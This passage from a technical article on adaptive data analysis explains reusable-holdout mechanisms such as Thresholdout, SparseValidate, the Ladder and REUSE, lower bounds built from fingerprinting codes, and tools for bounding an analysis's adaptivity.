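We can reconstruct this number. The correlation of a noise attribute is at least one standard deviation from zero about 32% of the time. The training and holdout correlations are both that large and have the same sign about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 attributes are selected. Their holdout correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. On the holdout set, the sum of 500 such attributes therefore has a mean of 7.6 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. It has the correct sign with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), which is 63%.

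When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the holdout set stayed reliable. For most noise attributes, the training and holdout correlations differed by less than the threshold of 0.04, so Thresholdout returned the training correlation and the analyst learned very little about the holdout labels. The final classifier overfitted the training set but not the holdout set, and Thresholdout's estimates of its accuracy were valid. These estimates could be wrong by up to 4 points when the training and holdout accuracies differed by less than the threshold.

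A mechanism could also prevent overfitting by revealing nothing about the holdout data, so Dwork and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some attributes did predict the label. They shifted the mean of each of 20 attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label. A vote of those 20 alone is right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and its reported accuracy was again valid.

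These results don't confirm the theorem, because the experiment didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold and noise were smaller than the proof requires, and they used normal noise instead of Laplace noise. With 10,000 holdout points, 10,000 queries and a budget of only one, the theorem gives an error margin of 144 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. De Stefani and Upfal therefore call the published graphs an idealised illustration. They add that the results depend crucially on a preprocessing step that appears in the code but not in the paper.

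### Validating results without noise

The second algorithm from the same paper, SparseValidate, adds no noise. The analyst submits any yes-or-no test of the holdout set, such as whether a classifier's holdout accuracy is more than 10 points below its training accuracy, and learns the exact result. The test can be a whole analysis, such as fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the holdout set and checking whether the parameters are close to those from the training set. The analyst can run at most m tests, of which at most B may report a failure.

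With at most B failures, only about m^B different records of results are possible. The description-length bound therefore implies that choosing a test adaptively, rather than fixing it in advance, multiplies the probability of a chance failure by at most about m^B.

Counting the possible records exactly gives a useful error margin even for the laboratory with 10,000 test points. Suppose it allows 1,000 tests and eight failures, and each test compares a classifier's holdout accuracy with its training accuracy. The analyst could submit any of about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ different classifiers, depending on the results. The union bound covers all of them with a margin of 4.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, while Thresholdout's theorem gives no guarantee at this sample size.

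SparseValidate reports that a result has failed but doesn't give a corrected value. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset for corrections, or letting the algorithm return a rounded value when a test fails. If the laboratory rounds its corrections to one of 20 values, the margin in the example rises to 5.9 points.

SparseValidate's budget can grow only in proportion to n, while Thresholdout's can grow nearly as fast as n². Thresholdout therefore allows more failures once the holdout set is large enough, but with the published constants, the set would have to be far larger than any in use.

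### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt apply the same counting argument to competition leaderboards. A leaderboard only has to show each team's best result so far, so it can ignore submissions that don't improve on it. Their algorithm, the Ladder, measures submissions by their loss, such as the share of wrong labels, and has a step size η. For each submission, it does one of two things:

- If the loss on the test set is lower than the displayed best by more than η, it displays the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
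- Otherwise, it displays the old best again.

With a step size of 1 point and a displayed best of 20%, a submission with a loss of 19.4% does not change the display. A loss of 18.7% changes it to 19%, and the team then needs a loss below 18% to change it again. A participant who makes many small random changes therefore gets almost no feedback.

The displayed loss can improve at most about 1/η times. To describe the entire history of the leaderboard, it is enough to list when each improvement happened and what the new value was. This takes about (1/η)·log(k/η) bits for k submissions. A large step gives a short description and so a small error from adaptivity, but it also makes the display coarser. The best compromise is a step of about n^(−1/3), and the error of the displayed best is then at most of order

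(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

with high probability, however the participants choose their submissions. For 10,000 test points and 1,000 submissions, the explicit bound gives an error of about 16 points at 95% confidence. For a million submissions, it gives about 19 points. The majority-vote attack makes a leaderboard with exact scores wrong by 10 points after 1,000 submissions and by 29 points after 10,000, so the Ladder's guarantee is useful mainly when there are very many submissions.

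Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can have a worst-case error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even if all the submissions are fixed in advance. They leave open whether an algorithm can reduce the error from the cube root to the square root.

Organisers can't easily choose a good step size in advance, so Blum and Hardt offer a version without this parameter. It displays a new loss if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, over the test points, of the difference in loss between the new submission and the previous best. With 10,000 test points, the required improvement is about 0.14 percentage points if the two submissions differ in correctness on 2% of the points, and about 0.7 if they differ on half. The rule resembles a significance test at the 15% level, but Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic because adaptive submissions invalidate the test.

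They tested this version against the majority-vote attack in their simulated contest. They strengthened the attack by including only submissions that had lowered the displayed loss in the vote. The final error still fell within the range expected by chance among k random submissions. Each improvement makes the next one less likely, so a random search produces only about log(k) improvements to combine.

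The Ladder must also work when nobody is attacking it. Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the results of a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle had used 3,600 test points for the public leaderboard and 8,400 private ones for the final leaderboard. Among the top ten, the Ladder swapped two places on the final leaderboard and rearranged three neighbouring places on the public one. These changes were not statistically significant. Only two of the submissions ranked second to tenth on the public leaderboard differed significantly from the leader on the private data. Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to the ranking of honest submissions, but not that it would prevent more serious overfitting.

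The guarantee for separate teams assumes that each team has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, M/α³ test points are enough to keep the error below α, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious design that runs one copy of the Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

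### Later uses, and agents that improve themselves

The reusable holdout attracted interest outside computer science. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, a review for medical researchers, calls it an "intriguing solution" for projects that can't set aside several test sets. Some later work also limits feedback but focuses on the narrower decision of whether to replace a model with a new version.

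*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) considers a developer who repeatedly updates a model and seeks approval for each update on the same test set. In one simulation, the test set had 800 observations and the developer could run 15 adaptive tests. The quality measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The final models had an average AUC of 0.80 under a procedure that accounts for an updating plan specified in advance, compared with 0.75 under the Bonferroni correction.

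AI agents that rewrite their own code or prompts raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they may test thousands of changes on one benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called REUSE. In each round, a program proposes K candidate changes. REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on a fixed evaluation set and either promotes one or rejects them all. The program receives only this decision, not the scores.

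For pass-or-fail tasks, the comparison uses only the tasks on which the candidate and the current system have different outcomes. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with probability at most one half, so REUSE calculates how likely so many wins would be in fair coin tosses. A candidate can pass only if this p-value is below a share of the total error probability α. In round t, after p promotions, the share for each candidate is

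α / ( t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) )

Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. Multiplied by K^p, it gives the number of possible histories, and the remaining factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The shares for all rounds, histories and candidates add up to at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion is a real improvement on the population of tasks. As in SparseValidate, rejections reduce the shares only slightly, because there are few possible histories with few promotions.

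The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows quickly over successive rounds. Suppose there are 2,000 evaluation tasks and eight candidates per round, α is 5%, and each candidate's outcomes differ from the current system's on 10% of tasks. Sun and colleagues' approximation then puts this minimum at about 2.7 points in the first round and about 6 points in round 100, after three promotions.

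Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on classifying forest types. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. They repeated this 30 times for each method and checked every promotion on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows the results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

| Method | Promotions per run | False promotions in all 30 runs | Final improvement |
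|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the highest-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Promoting the highest scorer led to almost the same final improvement as using REUSE, even though nearly a fifth of those highest-scorer promotions were false. The main benefit of REUSE in this experiment was that each promotion could be trusted.

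REUSE's advantage over the Bonferroni correction is harder to interpret. With eight candidates per round, REUSE's formula is stricter than the Bonferroni correction after the first promotion, yet REUSE promoted more candidates. The error budget alone can't explain this, so the two tests must have received different candidates. The experiment also covers only one classification task, and Sun and colleagues leave coding agents and language model training to future work.

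## Limits no mechanism can pass, and what changes them

For a fixed tolerance, n data points support only about n adaptive queries with exact averages or sample splitting, and about n² with the Gaussian mechanism. A known method can answer exponentially many, as with queries fixed in advance, but it takes an enormous amount of computing time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no mechanism that works for every population can answer that many quickly.

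### A guess that improves when it fails

*Private multiplicative weights*, which Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum published in 2010, resembles Thresholdout, but it replaces the training set with a guess at the whole population and corrects this guess whenever it fails. The guess is a list that gives every possible data point a probability. The mechanism works as follows:

1. It starts by giving all possible data points the same probability.
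2. When a query q arrives, it computes the average of q under the guess and uses a noisy test to compare this with the empirical average.
3. If the two are close, it returns the average under the guess.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the empirical average plus noise and corrects the guess. If the guess was too low, it multiplies the probability of each data point x by e^(ηq(x)), where η is a fixed step size. If the guess was too high, it multiplies by e^(−ηq(x)). It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

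Suppose each data point records whether a person smokes, drinks and exercises, so there are eight possible data points. In the sample, 80% of people smoke, but the initial guess is 50%. With η = 0.4, the first correction multiplies the probabilities of the four smoking records by 1.49, which raises the guess to 60%. If the analyst keeps asking about smoking, two more corrections bring the guess to 77%. The first correction also changes the answers to related queries, such as the share of people who both smoke and drink, which rises from 25% to 30%.

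The number of corrections has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of queries. To see why, measure the distance between the sample and the guess by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If there are |X| possible data points, the divergence starts at no more than ln|X|, and it can never fall below zero. Suppose the mechanism corrects the guess only when it is off by at least α. A correction with step size η then reduces the divergence by at least ηα − η²/8, which is 2α² for η = 4α. The mechanism therefore makes at most

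ln|X| / (2α²)

corrections. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are 2³⁰ possible data points, and for α = 0.1 the limit is about 1,040 corrections, even if the analyst asks a billion queries.

As in Thresholdout, the sparse vector technique makes agreements almost free, so only the corrections use up the privacy budget. With d yes-or-no attributes, the budget has to cover about d/α² corrections. Putting this into Thresholdout's sample-size bound gives

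n ≈ √d · log(k) / α³

for k queries, up to further logarithmic factors. This matches the figure in Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, where the number of queries at a fixed accuracy is exponential in roughly n/√d.

The drawback is that the mechanism must go through the whole list of possible data points to answer a query. With 30 attributes the list has about a billion entries, which a computer can handle, but with 100 attributes it has more than 10³⁰. The Gaussian mechanism evaluates the query only on the n points in the sample.

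### Tracing the sample with watermarks

A mechanism is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with n, d and the length of the program that computes the query. Hardt and Ullman proved that no efficient mechanism can answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about n², which matches the number the Gaussian mechanism can answer.

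Both proofs use fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to trace pirated films and software. A film company makes two slightly different versions of each scene and gives every customer a different combination. Pirates can mix scenes from their copies, but if they all have the same version of a scene, the pirated film must contain that version. With a suitable code, the company can trace the film to at least one of the pirates. It may not catch them all, because they might have copied just one person's film.

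With a television series, the company can do better by using an interactive fingerprinting code. The company traces one pirate from the early episodes, cancels that person's subscription, and continues with later episodes until it has caught every pirate.

In Steinke and Ullman's attack, possible data points take the place of customers, and the sample points are the pirates. The population is spread evenly over 2,000n possible data points, each consisting of a number and a secret key. The analyst knows all the keys, but the mechanism knows only those in its sample. Queries here take values between −1 and 1. In each round, the analyst does the following:

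1. Choose a probability p at random and give each possible data point a mark, which is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. In many rounds, give every point the same mark instead.
2. Encrypt each point's mark with that point's key. The query is a program that contains all the encrypted marks and uses the key in a data point to decrypt that point's own mark.
3. Round the mechanism's answer to +1 or −1 and update a score for every possible data point. If the answer is +1, a point with mark +1 gains √((1−p)/p) and a point with mark −1 loses √(p/(1−p)). If the answer is −1, reverse the signs.
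4. If a point's score passes a threshold, conclude that it is in the sample, and make all later queries 0 at that point.

The scoring rule gives more weight to rare marks. If only 10% of points have the mark +1 and the answer is +1, those points gain 3 and the others lose 1/3. Rounds in which all the marks are equal don't change the scores, but they constrain the mechanism's answers. If all the points in its sample have the mark +1, the other points may have it too, so the mechanism has to give a positive answer.

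The n² comes from comparing how fast scores grow for points outside and inside the sample. The mechanism can't read the marks of points outside its sample, so the score of such a point changes by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1 in each scored round. After ℓ queries, that score is typically about √ℓ from zero. Accurate answers have to follow the marks in the sample, and Steinke and Ullman prove that the sample points' total score rises by at least a constant amount per query on average. The average score of the n sample points is therefore about ℓ/n after ℓ queries, which exceeds √ℓ once ℓ is larger than about n².

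As the analyst identifies sample points, the mechanism can read fewer and fewer marks. Eventually every query is 0 on the whole sample, and the mechanism has to guess the true answer. The attack still works if the analyst wrongly identifies up to one in a thousand of the possible data points as sample points, because these errors hardly change the true answers.

Hardt and Ullman used an ordinary fingerprinting code, which identifies one sample point after about n² queries. Their analyst has to start again for each of the n points, so it needs about n³ queries.

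The attack works even against mechanisms that only have to be slightly accurate. Answers range from −1 to 1, so always answering 0 gives an error of at most 1. Steinke and Ullman show that no efficient mechanism can keep its errors below 0.99 on even slightly more than half of the queries. They conclude that an efficient mechanism "may as well be differentially private". Added noise can protect the sample for up to about n² queries. Beyond that, an efficient mechanism that stays accurate reveals nearly all of the sample to this analyst.

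The constants in the proof are large, however. With Steinke and Ullman's parameters, and a mechanism that must answer every query accurately, the attack takes about four million times n² queries. For 10,000 data points, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ queries. The theorem therefore describes how the number of queries can grow with n, but it can't be used to predict when a particular test set will become unreliable.

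### Why the attack needs cryptography

Hardt and Ullman first prove their result for what they call natural mechanisms, whose answers depend only on a query's values at the sample points. Exact averages and the Gaussian mechanism are both natural. The analyst needs no encryption against natural mechanisms, because they do not use the marks of points outside the sample.

Private multiplicative weights isn't natural, because it evaluates each query on every possible data point. If the marks weren't encrypted, an efficient mechanism might also read the marks outside its sample and use them to estimate the true average. Encryption stops any mechanism that can't break it, but private multiplicative weights has enough time to try every possible key.

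Secure encryption of this kind exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

The attack also requires data with enough attributes to hold the keys. If n is much larger than 2^d, the frequency of every possible data point in the sample is close to its probability, so exact sample averages are accurate for all queries at once. The basic assumption is only that breaking a key takes longer than any polynomial in the key's length, so the attack needs keys whose length is some fixed power of n, such as √n or n^(1/10), and the data must have at least that many attributes.

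The result extends to data with far fewer attributes under the stronger assumption that exponentially hard one-way functions exist. Reversing such a function takes time 2^(cλ) for inputs of λ bits and some constant c > 0. Keys whose length grows only slightly faster than log n are then secure against any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n, so the n² barrier applies whenever 2^d grows faster than every polynomial in n. The barrier can extend little further, because private multiplicative weights is efficient when 2^d is polynomial in n.

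With very many attributes, the barrier needs no assumption. A one-time pad hides each mark with a fresh random key bit, and no amount of computing can break it. Each query uses up one key bit, so each data point must hold about n² bits. Steinke and Ullman prove that with this many attributes, even a mechanism with unlimited computing power fails after about n² queries. Some real datasets are this wide, such as the genetic studies Hardt and Ullman mention, which have a few hundred patients and millions of genome positions, although nothing in such data resembles a list of secret keys.

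### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT with m variables takes time 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

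2^O(m · log log m / √log m)

apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

This doesn't affect the basic version of the n² barrier. One-way functions only need to take longer than polynomial time to reverse, and the new algorithm's running time is still far above any polynomial.

The refutation does rule out some exponentially hard one-way functions. If a circuit with s gates computes a function of λ input bits, the function can be inverted by solving a 3-SAT formula with one variable for each input bit and each gate. The clauses require every gate to work correctly and the output to equal the desired value. Any solution contains an input that produces this output, and a 3-SAT algorithm can find one by fixing the bits one at a time. The formula has λ + s variables, so if s is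 a constant multiple of λ, the new algorithm inverts the function faster than 2^(cλ) for every c > 0, and the function isn't exponentially hard.

This argument fails for larger circuits. If s is about λ², the formula has so many variables that the algorithm's time bound is worse than trying all 2^λ inputs. The attack on mechanisms only requires encryption that runs in polynomial time, so it can use functions with circuits of this size. The refutation therefore does not settle whether the stronger assumption holds.

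Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would remove one possible justification for believing that one-way functions exist. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* gives conditions under which the hypothesis would imply their existence.

Even if every exponentially hard candidate failed, the barrier would weaken only gradually. For example, if reversing the best one-way function took time 2^√λ, keys slightly longer than a multiple of (log n)² would be enough. The attack would then need data with somewhat more attributes, but still far fewer than n.

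### An analyst who already knows the population

The analyst in these attacks knows the whole population, including all the secret keys, and so could calculate every true answer and would have no reason to ask. One could therefore object that the barrier comes from this unequal knowledge and not from adaptivity.

Sam Elder made this objection in 2016 and proposed a Bayesian model in which the analyst and the mechanism start with the same beliefs about the population. Even in this model, Elder used error-correcting codes to construct a problem on which a large family of mechanisms, including all those known at the time, can answer only about n⁴ adaptive queries. This limit is much weaker than n² but still far from exponential.

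In 2023, Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Eliad Tsfadia showed that the n² barrier holds even when the analyst starts with no knowledge of the population. In their *balanced model*, one algorithm chooses the population and another asks the queries, and the two can communicate only through the mechanism's answers.

Their attack replaces ordinary encryption with a form of public-key encryption in which a single public key serves many numbered recipients. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message to any recipient, but only that recipient's secret key can decrypt it. Every data point contains the same public key, along with its own number and secret key. The analyst first asks for the public key, one bit per query. All data points agree on each bit, so the true answer is exactly 0 or 1, and an accurate mechanism has to reveal it. The analyst can then encrypt a mark for every possible data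 point without knowing any secret keys, and continue as before.

Public-key encryption is a stronger assumption than one-way functions. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia show that efficient attacks in the balanced model need this stronger assumption, at least if they have the same structure as the known ones, because any such attack could be used to build public-key cryptography.

This answers the objection about the analyst's knowledge, but the population is still artificial. A mechanism might be able to answer more than n² queries if it only has to work for more ordinary populations, or if the analyst's adaptivity is limited.

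### Populations that resemble a known one

Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, describes a class of populations for which an efficient mechanism can answer exponentially many adaptive queries. The mechanism and the analyst both need a program that generates random data points from a known distribution, called the prior. The population P is unknown, but it must be λ-dense, which means that for every possible data point x,

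P(x) ≤ prior(x)/λ

With λ = 1/2, for example, no data point can be more than twice as likely under P as under the prior. This holds if P is the distribution of records from the prior that pass an unknown filter, as long as at least half of them pass.

In a more useful example, from machine learning, a researcher can generate realistic inputs, such as the settings of a simulated experiment, but doesn't know the rule that labels each input 1 or −1. The researcher's prior pairs each generated input with a random label. Half the time the random label is correct, so each correctly labelled example is twice as likely under P as under the prior. The population is therefore 1/2-dense, however complicated the rule is.

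Huh's mechanism also keeps a guess and corrects it when it fails. The guess is a function w that estimates the ratio P(x)/prior(x), and the mechanism doesn't store a probability for every possible data point. The function starts at 0 everywhere. Queries take the values 1 and −1, and the average of q under the guess is the average of q(x)·w(x) over the prior. If this average is too high by at least α, the mechanism subtracts αq(x) from w(x), and if it is too low by at least α, it adds αq(x).

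After any number of corrections, w is a sum of earlier queries, each multiplied by ±α, so the mechanism needs to store only those queries. It can estimate any average by sampling points from the prior.

Each correction lowers the average squared difference between w and the true ratio, taken over the prior, by at least 2α·α − α² = α². This average starts at no more than 1/λ, because the true ratio never exceeds 1/λ and has an average of 1, so there can be at most 1/(λα²) corrections. Unlike the limit for private multiplicative weights, this one doesn't depend on the number of attributes. Huh's full algorithm must allow for estimation errors, so its limit is about 128/(λα²).

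The mechanism adds no noise to protect the sample. Its guarantee comes from description length, because a list of the corrections is enough to reconstruct the whole interaction once the random choices are fixed. Each entry contains the number of the round, a rounded answer and the direction of the correction. A union bound over all possible lists shows that

n ≈ log(k/α)/(λα⁴)

data points are enough for k queries, plus a term of order log(1/δ)/α² for a failure probability of δ. The logarithmic dependence on k is the best possible, because even queries fixed in advance require it.

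This doesn't contradict the n² barrier, because the population in the attack is extremely sparse. With a sample of 10,000 points and 128-bit keys, the population contains only 20 million of the roughly 10⁴⁶ possible combinations of number and key. Relative to a uniform prior, λ is less than 10⁻³⁸, and the sample size in Huh's bound is proportional to 1/λ. A prior concentrated on those 20 million points would fix this, but the mechanism would need all the keys to use it.

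At realistic sizes, the explicit constants make the method much worse than adding noise. For a 1/2-dense population, a million queries and a tolerance of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1 (five percentage points of test accuracy), Huh's proof requires about 6.3 billion data points, while the formula of Jung and colleagues for the Gaussian mechanism requires roughly 40 million. Huh's method would need less data than the Gaussian mechanism only with tens of billions of queries. As written, the algorithm would also draw about 8 × 10¹⁷ random points from the prior for each of the million answers. Its running time is polynomial, which counts as efficient in theory, but nobody could run it at this scale.

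Huh relaxes the density condition somewhat, requiring only that some dense population give nearly the same answers as the actual population to every query the analyst might ask. No one yet knows how weak the condition can become before the n² barrier returns.

### When data points depend on one another

All of these results assume that the data points are independent, but a health survey may include several members of one family, and a sensor's readings usually resemble the ones just before.

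If the entries in a sample can depend on each other without restriction, even one query fixed in advance can be impossible to answer accurately. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* gives an example with two populations. In both, the sample is n copies of 1/2 with probability 50%. Otherwise it is n zeros in the first population and n ones in the second. A mechanism that receives copies of 1/2 cannot determine whether the true average is 1/4 or 3/4.

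Researchers can exclude such cases by limiting how strongly the data points depend on one another, but there are many ways to measure dependence and none is obviously best. In 2016, Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund proposed limiting the queries instead. A query is (τ, γ)-concentrated if, on a fresh sample, its empirical average differs from its true average by τ or more with probability at most γ. If the analyst fixes such queries in advance, their empirical averages are good answers by definition. By Hoeffding's inequality, every statistical query on independent data is (τ, γ)-concentrated with γ = 2·exp(−2nτ²).

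Bassily and Freund showed that added noise also protects adaptive concentrated queries. They used *typical stability*, which requires a mechanism to have nearly the same output distribution on any two typical samples. Differential privacy instead requires this for every pair of samples that differ in one point, typical or not.

*Tight Bounds* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer) gives a simpler proof. It compares the real mechanism, which adds Laplace noise to empirical averages, with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the true averages. The imaginary mechanism never uses the sample, so its answers reveal nothing about the sample, and the analyst's queries can be treated as if they were fixed in advance. While the empirical and true averages stay within τ of each other, Laplace noise of scale b makes any answer at most e^(τ/b) times as likely from one mechanism as from the other. By the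 same argument as in advanced composition, the two transcripts remain hard to distinguish for about (b/τ)² queries. For a fixed accuracy, the real mechanism can therefore answer about 1/τ² queries, up to logarithmic factors, provided that γ is small enough.

With independent data, most empirical averages are within about 1/√n of the true ones. Setting τ = 1/√n gives about n queries, compared with n² for independent data. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer prove that mechanisms that add independent noise from a fixed distribution can't close this gap.

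Their construction divides the possible data points into 1/τ groups of equal size and numbers the points within each group. A single random number j determines the whole sample, which consists of the j-th point of every group, each repeated τn times. With n = 10,000 and τ = 0.05, the sample contains one point from each of 20 groups, each repeated 500 times. The analyst therefore only has to find j to know the whole sample.

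In each round, the analyst picks p at random between 0 and 1 and submits a query that is 1 on each point of the first group with probability p, and 0 everywhere else. The sample contains only one point of the first group, which makes up a fraction τ of the sample. The empirical average is therefore either 0 or τ, and the true average lies between the two. The query is concentrated because its empirical average is within τ of its true average on every sample.

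After receiving the answer a, the analyst adds

(a − pτ) · (q(x) − p)

to the score of each point x in the first group. For the point that is in the sample, this is τ/6 on average, because the answer tends to be higher when the query is 1 there. For every other point the average is 0. The noise doesn't change these averages, since it is independent of the query and has mean zero, so it cancels out over many rounds.

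Once one score stands out, the analyst knows j. The last query is 1 on the points in the sample and 0 elsewhere, so its empirical average is 1, but its true average is close to 0. This query is concentrated too, because a fresh sample would almost never have the same j.

The number of rounds depends on how far one distinct data point can move an average. If a point moves the average by s and the noise has a fixed size, detecting the shift takes about 1/s² answers. With independent data, a point typically appears once, so s is 1/n and the analyst needs about n² answers. In this construction, a point appears τn times, so s is τ and about 1/τ² answers are enough to test one candidate.

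To single out the right j among all the candidates, the analyst must multiply this by the logarithm of their number. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer use about 1/γ candidates when γ is small. If γ has the value that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent data, the logarithm is about 2nτ², so the total is about

(1/τ²) · 2nτ² = 2n

rounds, up to a constant factor. The τ cancels, so the limit is proportional to n for every τ large enough for this calculation to apply.

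If τ is smaller, γ is so large that the analyst can try every candidate. With 10,000 data points and τ = 0.02, there are only about 1,500 candidates, so by making one query for each, the analyst is certain to try the one that describes the actual sample.

The proof does not rule out mechanisms that do something other than add independent noise from a fixed distribution. It is not known whether any of them can efficiently answer substantially more than n concentrated queries.

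## Tighter bounds for analysts who are only partly adaptive

The attacks behind the n² barrier use long chains of queries, but many ordinary analyses use short ones. In the majority-vote attack, only the last of the 1,001 queries depends on earlier answers, so the laboratory can defeat it by splitting its 10,000 test points in half and scoring the 1,000 random classifiers on one half and the final vote on the other. All 1,001 scores are then within 3.3 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The Gaussian mechanism guarantees only that they are within 53 percentage points, because its bound allows each query to depend on all earlier answers.

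### Paying for rounds instead of queries

Suppose an analyst asks k queries in r rounds, and the mechanism uses a fresh part of the sample for each round instead of each query. The argument for sample splitting still applies, because the analyst fixes a round's queries before seeing any answer from that round's part. The total is now proportional to r instead of k:

n = r · ln(2k/δ) / (2α²)

With one round, this is the requirement for queries fixed in advance, and with k rounds it is ordinary sample splitting. For 10,000 queries, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, each round needs 645 points. The Gaussian mechanism needs about 920,000 points for the same queries, so splitting by round needs less data for up to about 1,400 rounds.

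This method requires knowing where each round begins. Dwork and colleagues give an algorithm, EffectiveRounds, that needs only a limit on the number of rounds. It divides the sample into r small estimation sets and one large detection set. It then works like Thresholdout, with the current estimation set as the training set and the detection set as the holdout set. But whenever the two averages are far apart, it also discards the current estimation set and moves on to the next.

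Each round can cause at most one such replacement. When the algorithm detects the first overfitted query of a round, it switches to an unused estimation set. The analyst had already fixed the rest of the round's queries, so they are independent of the new set.

If a new round doesn't cause overfitting, the algorithm keeps the same estimation set, so an engineer who tunes a model over hundreds of rounds may use up only a few sets. But someone must still decide before the first query how many sets to create.

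Large constants are again a problem. The published algorithm needs 1,156·r·ln(12/β)/τ² data points for tolerance τ and failure probability β per query, and nearly all of them go into the detection set. The table shows the requirements for 10,000 queries in three rounds, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence.

| Method | What the designer must know | Data points |
|---|---|---|
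| A fresh part for each query | Number of queries | 6.4 million |
| Gaussian mechanism | Number of queries | 920,000 |
| EffectiveRounds, published constants | Limits on the numbers of queries and rounds | 5.1 million |
| A fresh part for each round | Where each round begins | 1,900 |

EffectiveRounds grows only with log k, but with three rounds it needs less data than the Gaussian mechanism only beyond about 400,000 queries.

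### Counting rounds from the code

If the analyst is a program, its code can show how many rounds it will need. Liu and colleagues built a tool called AdaptFun that computes an upper bound on this number without running the program. Their running example is the feature-selection analysis with 401 queries and two rounds:

```
1  a = 0
2  j = 400
3  while j > 0:
4      x = query(attribute j × label)
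5      a = a + x
6      j = j − 1
7  y = query(label × a)
```

Liu and colleagues define a program's adaptivity using a graph with a node for each assignment. An arrow leads from node A to node B if changing B's value could change A's value or whether the program reaches A. Each node's weight is the number of times its line runs. The adaptivity is the largest number of queries on any walk that follows the arrows and visits no node more times than its weight.

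In the example, y depends on a, and a depends on x. The walk from y through a to x contains two queries. Line 4 runs 400 times, but its queries don't use earlier answers, so no arrow leads from x back to a or to x itself. The walk therefore ends at x, and the adaptivity is 2.

Suppose we change line 4 to query(attribute j × a). Now x depends on a, which depends on earlier values of x, so a walk can go back and forth between them 400 times. The number of queries is still 401, but the adaptivity has risen from 2 to 401.

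The exact graph depends on how the program behaves on every possible input, so AdaptFun estimates it from the code:

- **Arrows.** It traces how values flow between variables and which conditions control which lines.
- **Weights.** It bounds how often each loop runs, as a formula in the program's inputs.
- **Longest walk.** It bounds the number of queries in each group of nodes that form cycles, replaces the group with a single node, and finds the longest path through what remains.

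Liu and colleagues prove that AdaptFun's estimate is never below the adaptivity as they define it. The estimate can be too high, because the tool doesn't track which branches can follow one another. For example, one program has a loop of k steps with two queries in different branches, and each query runs only in every second step. The true adaptivity is k + 1, but AdaptFun's estimate is about 2k.

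Liu and colleagues choose a safeguard by comparing √(number of queries) with A·√log(number of queries), where A is the estimated adaptivity. They use data splitting if the first is much larger, Gaussian noise if the second is much larger, and Thresholdout if the two are close. The values are 20 and 4.9 for the original program, so the rule selects splitting, and 20 and about 980 for the changed one, so it selects noise. Liu and colleagues call this a rough heuristic because it ignores constants. It also uses a looser bound than the one above, because the error grows with r rather than √r.

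They tested the tool on 25 programs and found its bound tight for most of them. It analysed a 502-line program in just over a second, but a 46-line program took 85 minutes, and it could not finish analysing three programs with many nested loops. A coarser version analysed each of those three in under 0.02 seconds.

They also measured the error of 17 analyses under each safeguard. The tool's heuristic usually picked the best safeguard. In the largest version of the two-round program, the root mean square error was 0.050 without protection, 0.031 with Gaussian noise and 0.028 with splitting, which the tool chose. For logistic regression with 1,000 rounds, the tool chose Gaussian noise, which reduced the error from 0.216 to 0.014, while splitting reduced it only to 0.209. The tool's worst choice was for a small analysis that repeats its queries, where the recommended noise raised the error from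 0.75 to 6.01.

AdaptFun can only count dependencies in the code. If a researcher looks at the output and then writes a second program, the two programs together have more rounds than either has alone.

### When the selection rule is known

When the analyst's whole decision rule is known, a correction can be much more precise. In the field of selective inference, statisticians calculate how a result would be distributed by chance, given that the rule selected it.

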